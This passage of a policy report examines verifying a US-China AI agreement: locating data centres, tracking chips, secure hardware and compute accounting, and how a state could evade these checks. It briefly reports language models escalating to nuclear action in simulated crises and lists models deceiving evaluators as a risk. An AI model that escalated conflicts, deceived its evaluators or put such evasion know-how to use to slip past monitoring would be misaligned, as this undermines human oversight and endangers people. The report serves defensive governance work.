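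The declaration does not mention cutting or limiting weapons, though Trump had spoken that day of reducing their number. Hilotin (2026) points out in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that it sets no deadline or format for the dialogue. Its other sentence on the subject, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeats a line China had already signed in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Xi also called for crisis-prevention mechanisms and regular high-level contact, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. China has agreed to talk about avoiding accidents and stopping other countries from getting the bomb, both of which would help it without requiring it to give up any warheads.

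### Conditions and exceptions

China has usually joined a treaty when it had equal or privileged status, when it gained money or technology, and when the rules left it free to catch up. Each of these conditions has exceptions.

Status matters to China when it decides whether to join a treaty, but it has never been enough on its own. The NPT made China one of five recognised nuclear powers, and the Montreal Protocol's fund gave poor countries as many votes as rich ones. Three-way nuclear talks would offer China even more prestige by seating it beside the two largest nuclear powers, but it has turned them down for decades.

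Money and technology explain well why China joined the Montreal Protocol and the IAEA, but not why it signed the test ban, since nobody paid it to do so. They also explain China's promises on Iran less well than American officials may have hoped. The United States offered to activate an agreement on civilian nuclear trade in return, but Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their industry could already buy from Russia, France and Canada. Their leaders had mainly wanted better relations with Washington.

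The freedom to catch up is the strongest of the three. It explains both of China's outright refusals, to join the Partial Test Ban in 1963 and to accept limits on warheads today. The comprehensive test ban fits this pattern even though it preserved an American lead, because China had completed its most urgent tests, could still build as many warheads as it liked, and has never ratified the treaty.

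Concern for its reputation was the strongest pressure on China to join the NPT and sign the test ban. In both cases, it was about to become the only nuclear power blocking something developing countries wanted. Nuclear arms talks put little pressure of this kind on Beijing, because most governments blame the United States and Russia, which each have thousands of warheads.

Chinese arms-control experts probably had less influence on the decisions to join than on what happened afterwards. The foreign ministry set up its arms-control department only in 1997, after China had signed all three major treaties of the decade. Individuals such as Sha clearly mattered earlier, but Gill and Medeiros found that even supporters of the test ban argued for it on grounds of national interest. Once China had joined the treaties, it had experts who knew their American counterparts and had reasons to keep talking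 to them. Medeiros (2001) writes that in 2000, while Washington and Beijing had frozen their formal talks on weapons proliferation, officials from both countries still met to prepare for an NPT conference. The conference ended with its first full agreement since 1985.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a ban on one dangerous kind of AI experiment, and China signed it only after finishing the nuclear tests it most needed. Chinese AI companies are still several months behind the American frontier and short of chips, so Beijing may feel that it has not yet done the AI experiments it most needs.

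## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Neither government is likely to accept a limit on AI development if the other could break it unnoticed. If the United States and China agreed to ban training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times what GPT-4 took, inspectors would have to find the data centres, count the chips in them, and establish what the chips were doing, all while protecting each country's secrets. Methods for finding data centres and counting chips already exist, though a determined state could defeat some of them. Establishing what the chips were doing depends on technology that is mostly still in development, unless both countries let inspectors stay inside their data centres.

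### The size of a forbidden training run

During training, an Nvidia H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of its top speed, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. Each chip draws 700 watts, as Scher and colleagues note, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling need power too. At 1.4 kW per chip in total, the run would use about 40 MW continuously.

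The limit negotiators choose would determine how much inspectors have to look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of checking them, and four of the eight set a ceiling on training.

| Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Proposals that use it | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
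| 10²⁶ | None (the example above) | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | 290,000 | 400 MW |

A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. Over a year, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 7,900 chips and 11 MW. But the model might be well behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

### Finding the data centres

Satellites should be able to find a 40 MW site if nobody has tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs rows of cooling towers or large water chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and that much cooling equipment would look unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of the very large ones.

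Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. They acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

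Electricity use could also help reveal large data centres. Scher and colleagues note that power lines serving large industrial sites are visible even in public satellite images. Utility records would reveal more, because most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a training run uses about the same amount around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though it probably misses some in China. That list would be manageable to investigate, even with cryptocurrency mines and some factories added. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would add millions of ordinary businesses.

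Inspectors can't tell from power use what a data centre is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake other work, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Foreign governments also need the host country's help to see utility records, but can use satellites without it.

Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. They still think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Some writers have suggested a state might put its computers under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough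 to train a frontier model.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips rather than buildings, because buildings can be disguised, while chips remain recognisable wherever they are kept. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Each country would declare the chips it had, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits.

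The count would start out incomplete, because Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 runs like the one in the example.

Smuggled chips would be especially awkward for China to declare. It has probably received hundreds of thousands of them, and by declaring them it would admit that its companies had evaded American export controls and might expose their suppliers. The United States would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for chips that China declared by an agreed date.

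New chips are easier to track. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. Officials from each bloc of countries would be present at the factories, and the chips would travel in packaging that shows if anyone has opened it.

Timing a chip's replies to a server could also help to prove where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within a hundredth of a second can't be more than 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method fails if somebody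 extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then reply in its place.

The United States could try some of these checks on the chips it already exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centres by video, comparing what customers say they are computing with the business they are in, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. Governments could then learn which methods work before a treaty depended on them. But Chinese officials might come to see the methods as tools of American export policy and be less willing to accept them in an agreement between equals.

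### Establishing what the chips are doing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of this step. Their study is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and had not gone through peer review. They consider only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors have to answer four questions about it:

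- Did the declared work really take place as described?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do any large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Are there hidden data centres, or large numbers of chips scattered across many places?

A state that wanted to cheat would do so in whatever way inspectors were least able to detect. Excellent monitoring of known data centres is therefore of little use if the state can easily build a hidden one.

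Inspectors would check known sites mainly through compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work it can prove it did. The run in the example would use about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out such a run. If the ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9%. A country with ten such sites could hide a small part of a run at each one, so inspectors would need to add up the unexplained hours across all of them.

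Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Governments could in principle answer all four questions with any one layer, so they could use several in case one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps records of its own work | Reveals the most about what the chip did | Both sides must trust the chip, and may have to replace older ones |
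| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips send one another | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs of work | Can fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Simple and ready to use | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
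| Staff interviews | Inspectors compare what employees tell them | Simple, and used before | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | May need no permission | Others can't easily confirm the findings |

The first layer relies on secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved system software. The manufacturer usually approves the software now, but an agreement could transfer that power to inspectors. The approved software would save copies of a model at intervals during training and sign them with the chip's secret key. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of training and check whether they got the same result.

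Many chips already have some of these features, but their designers meant them to protect commercial data, not to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a secure area inside ordinary processors from which researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets. He adds that the secure features on AI chips did not yet cover work split across many chips, which includes all frontier training.

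Chips training a model together must constantly exchange data. A network tap copies this traffic, and a separate computer checks it against the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the device sits on the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. It provides raw evidence of what went in and out, but doesn't help find undeclared data centres.

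Analogue sensors reveal less about what a data centre is computing but are harder to fool with software. They can show that it did far more computing than it declared, but a small violation could be lost in their margin of error. Software that identifies AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, Ansari reports, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

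Governments could also make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that training needs. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors would not have to see any code. But Ansari rates such limits as speculative if manufacturers have to build them into the chips, and warns that new training methods need less communication. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, so the limits would probably still work for a while.

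When the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly intrusive steps: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, closer monitoring and finally a temporary shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the most reliable safeguard, since checking that a machine is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. A shutdown would be costly for a company whose customers depended on the same chips.

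### What employees could reveal

Building and running a large data centre takes many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and useful for almost any rule. An interviewer could ask engineers separately what they worked on in a given month, then compare their answers with the data centre's records.

A Chinese engineer who reported a secret government project would risk prison, and so might an American with a security clearance. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. An agreement could require both countries to allow confidential reports to an international body, but an engineer might reasonably doubt that their government would keep the promise. Whistleblowers are also less useful for detecting small projects, because a handful of trusted people can keep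 a secret more easily than a thousand.

None of these methods has to be perfect. Two independent layers that each detected a quarter of violations in time would together detect about 44%, slightly more than the rate needed to deter cheating in the earlier two-state example. But a government hiding a data centre would try to defeat every layer at once, by disguising the building and choosing loyal staff, so the real figure would probably be lower.

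All the methods start from companies' own reports, but the UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not remove the need for external oversight.

### Protecting secrets during the checks

AI inspections face the same trade-off between transparency and security that delayed arms control in the Cold War. Theft would be easier at a data centre than at a missile factory, because an inspector could leave with a copy of a model that had cost billions to develop.

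Computer scientists have found ways to check private data without revealing it. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its own data and prove to another that it used the right program and data, while the other party sees only the result. For an AI agreement, the result might be just "pass" or "fail".

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance at the scale of AI. The first is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted except inside a program that both sides approved. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model confidentially. The second is a small computing cluster that both countries guard. A company would send its models, data and code into the cluster, inspectors would run their tests there, and the cluster would release only a small amount of information.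 Both countries would have to trust the equipment, but not each other's promises about what happened inside.

That trust would be hard to establish, because a manufacturer can hide a weakness in a chip's design. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest three remedies:

- Experts from both sides could examine an existing design and ask for the reason behind every choice.
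- The two sides could develop a new design together.
- Each device could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if they disagreed.

The third is the easiest to imagine between countries that don't trust each other, because each would rely on its own processor to catch tricks in the other's. But both countries would need to trust the protective case around the two processors, and Aarne and Petrie think physical defences are harder to verify than software or circuit designs. Each side might therefore build the cases for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

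Testing finished devices would also help. If inspectors took apart one in every 1,000 devices and 1,000 had been tampered with, Aarne and Petrie calculate a 63% chance of finding at least one of the altered devices. If all 29,000 chips in the example had been tampered with, inspectors would be almost certain to find one, as long as they could recognise the tampering.

### What exists now and what needs research

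Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He finds that the methods an international treaty most needs are among the least developed. The table combines his ratings with Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Method | Readiness | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections, cameras and chip counts | Available | None, once governments allow access |
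| Basic monitoring of power use | Available | None for a rough estimate of computing activity |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Available | None for the technology |
| Chip registry and location checks by software | Near-term | Engineering work, but no basic research |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Needs research | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Secure records in the chip, proof of training | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |
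| Large runs that start only with several governments' approval | Speculative | No estimate |

According to a 2024 study that Ansari cites, secure chips would be widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if leading chip companies began serious work on them at the end of 2026. Adding an early version of a secure processor to existing chips would take an estimated two years, but Ansari reports that its designers expect strong protection against physical attack to take several years.

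Others are somewhat more optimistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It finds that some agreements could rely on existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

Engineers have begun to build prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also reports that Lucid Computing is testing monitoring methods on racks of H100s, and that a government-funded team is attacking those methods and publishing the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in the field, but tests by attackers are the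 kind of evidence that governments would need. Neither project is close to the scale of a frontier data centre.

It is difficult to prove even that chips are only answering users' questions rather than training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, gives three possible standards for such a check, one of which is to account for more than 95% of the chips' computation. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

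For the next few years, the most dependable checks would also be the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart write that physical access can often replace missing technology, so they think many agreements would be verifiable even if governments needed them soon. Inspectors living at a data centre could watch the cables, cameras and meters directly. If governments insisted on sealed devices that revealed almost nothing, they would have to wait for further research.

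### What would weaken the checks over time

Better algorithms are the greatest long-term threat to verification, because they reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched xAI's Grok 4 with far less compute. Training it would take only about 1,700 H100s for 100 days and a little over 2 MW. A site that size is well below what satellites can reliably find. A ceiling on training compute would have to fall as algorithms improved, and would eventually be too low for inspectors to enforce.

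Baker and colleagues doubt that an agreement could prevent any particular AI ability forever. They think governments could use verification to oversee the most advanced models while preparing defences against what those models can do, such as by repairing vulnerable computer networks. Governments could gain more time by also limiting chip production and some research on algorithms, but these limits would have major drawbacks.

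Spreading computing across several sites would help a state avoid detection. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could complete the run in the example. Each would use about 7 MW, so satellites might miss them all. Training across distant sites is slower and harder to organise, but a state breaking a treaty might accept that. Inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centres, which is another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips.

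Chips made in China would make supply-chain records less reliable. American officials can ask Nvidia and TSMC how many chips they have made, but they can't ask Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. But only China could report the true output of its known factories, so inspectors would need to watch production there, and China would presumably demand the same at factories supplying American companies. Huawei still makes far less AI compute than Nvidia, so the possible error in the count is small today, but it will grow as Chinese production does.

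A ceiling on training also doesn't cover the computing a developer uses afterwards, either to train a finished model further or to let it work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for the further training. Limits on the use of finished models would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to know where every copy was running. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing copies from leaving a secure data centre and monitoring it closely, but this is impossible once a company has published a model's parameters.

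Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy divides verification into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and preventing violations at monitored sites. They conclude that tracking and prevention become more expensive as the ceiling falls but should remain possible, whereas the search for hidden sites eventually fails, which makes it the most important of these weaknesses. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so their conclusion may be too hopeful for a treaty that left each government to inspect its own companies.

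### Why human control of weapons is harder to check

Most of these methods are of little help in checking compliance with the understanding Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen that a human should be involved in major military action. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

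Inspectors may be unable to find small military AI systems. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could enforce some limits on large military models by examining their training data, but note that small-scale AI is often enough for a narrow military task. Training a program to recognise tanks does not take 29,000 chips, and the trained program may run on one chip inside a drone.

Inspectors would also have nothing physical to measure. Under the INF Treaty, they could rely on readings such as neutron counts, and experts on both sides agreed what these meant. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour. Researchers are studying models' internal calculations to work out how they reach decisions, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

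Watching how a system behaves gives only limited reassurance. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played military and foreign-policy leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A short inspection could easily miss behaviour that appears once in several hundred trials. An army could also install different software after the inspectors left.

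Each weapon system could keep a secure record of every human approval. The record could show that an officer approved 60 targets in an hour and rejected none, which would suggest that the machine was really making the decisions. But it couldn't show whether an officer who spent ten minutes on a decision had understood the computer's advice. Armies would also be very reluctant to share such records, because doing so would reveal how quickly their forces could act and what information they had.

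A rule that keeps humans in control matters most in wartime, when inspections would probably have stopped. A country could follow the rule in peacetime and remove the humans on the first day of a war. It might not have decided to do this in advance, in which case spies would have no plan to find.

Governments would have to fall back on doctrine, exercises and intelligence to check compliance. That might be enough for a promise that both armies wanted to keep anyway. Neither army has much to gain from a machine that starts a war by mistake, but both might be tempted to let machines act alone if they thought it would help them win a war.

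### The checks each commitment needs

Talks need no inspections, because each government can judge for itself how much it learns from them.

Incident notification needs a domestic reporting system and a way to investigate incidents afterwards. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the channel was not yet working and that officials had mostly relied on direct contact. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two countries consult after each incident and review what happened. They could then compare their network records and ask why a warning had arrived late. Whistleblowers might also reveal accidents a company had hidden.

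Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements for shared testing standards: the inspectors must have the right model, the test must be secure for both sides, and it must measure something useful. Confidential computing could help with the first two by showing that the model being tested is the same one the company offers to customers. Researchers have made less progress on the third because they still disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities.

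Chinese officials already have some of the access that such tests would need. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also asks developers to check safety during training and lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk. But like version 2.0, it isn't binding, and Chinese rules don't give any independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory. Beijing would have to decide whether to share its regulators' findings or let foreigners run the tests.

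The United States and China would largely have to trust each other to follow limits on how AI is used, supported by intelligence gathering and any records they shared after an incident. A promise not to use AI for large cyberattacks would be slightly easier to check than a promise to keep weapons under human control, because the victim might detect an attack and trace it.

Checking limits on AI development requires almost every method: satellites, power records, a chip registry, inspections, compute accounting and evidence from staff. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by Chinese and Western researchers, divides the possible methods into those based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and calls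 for research that both countries can trust.

A lower ceiling on training compute would require more intrusive inspections. At 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on a small number of enormous data centres, under rules like those China already accepts for visits to declared chemical plants. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden training run would need only about 290 chips, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every advanced AI chip in both countries, including those in universities and small companies.
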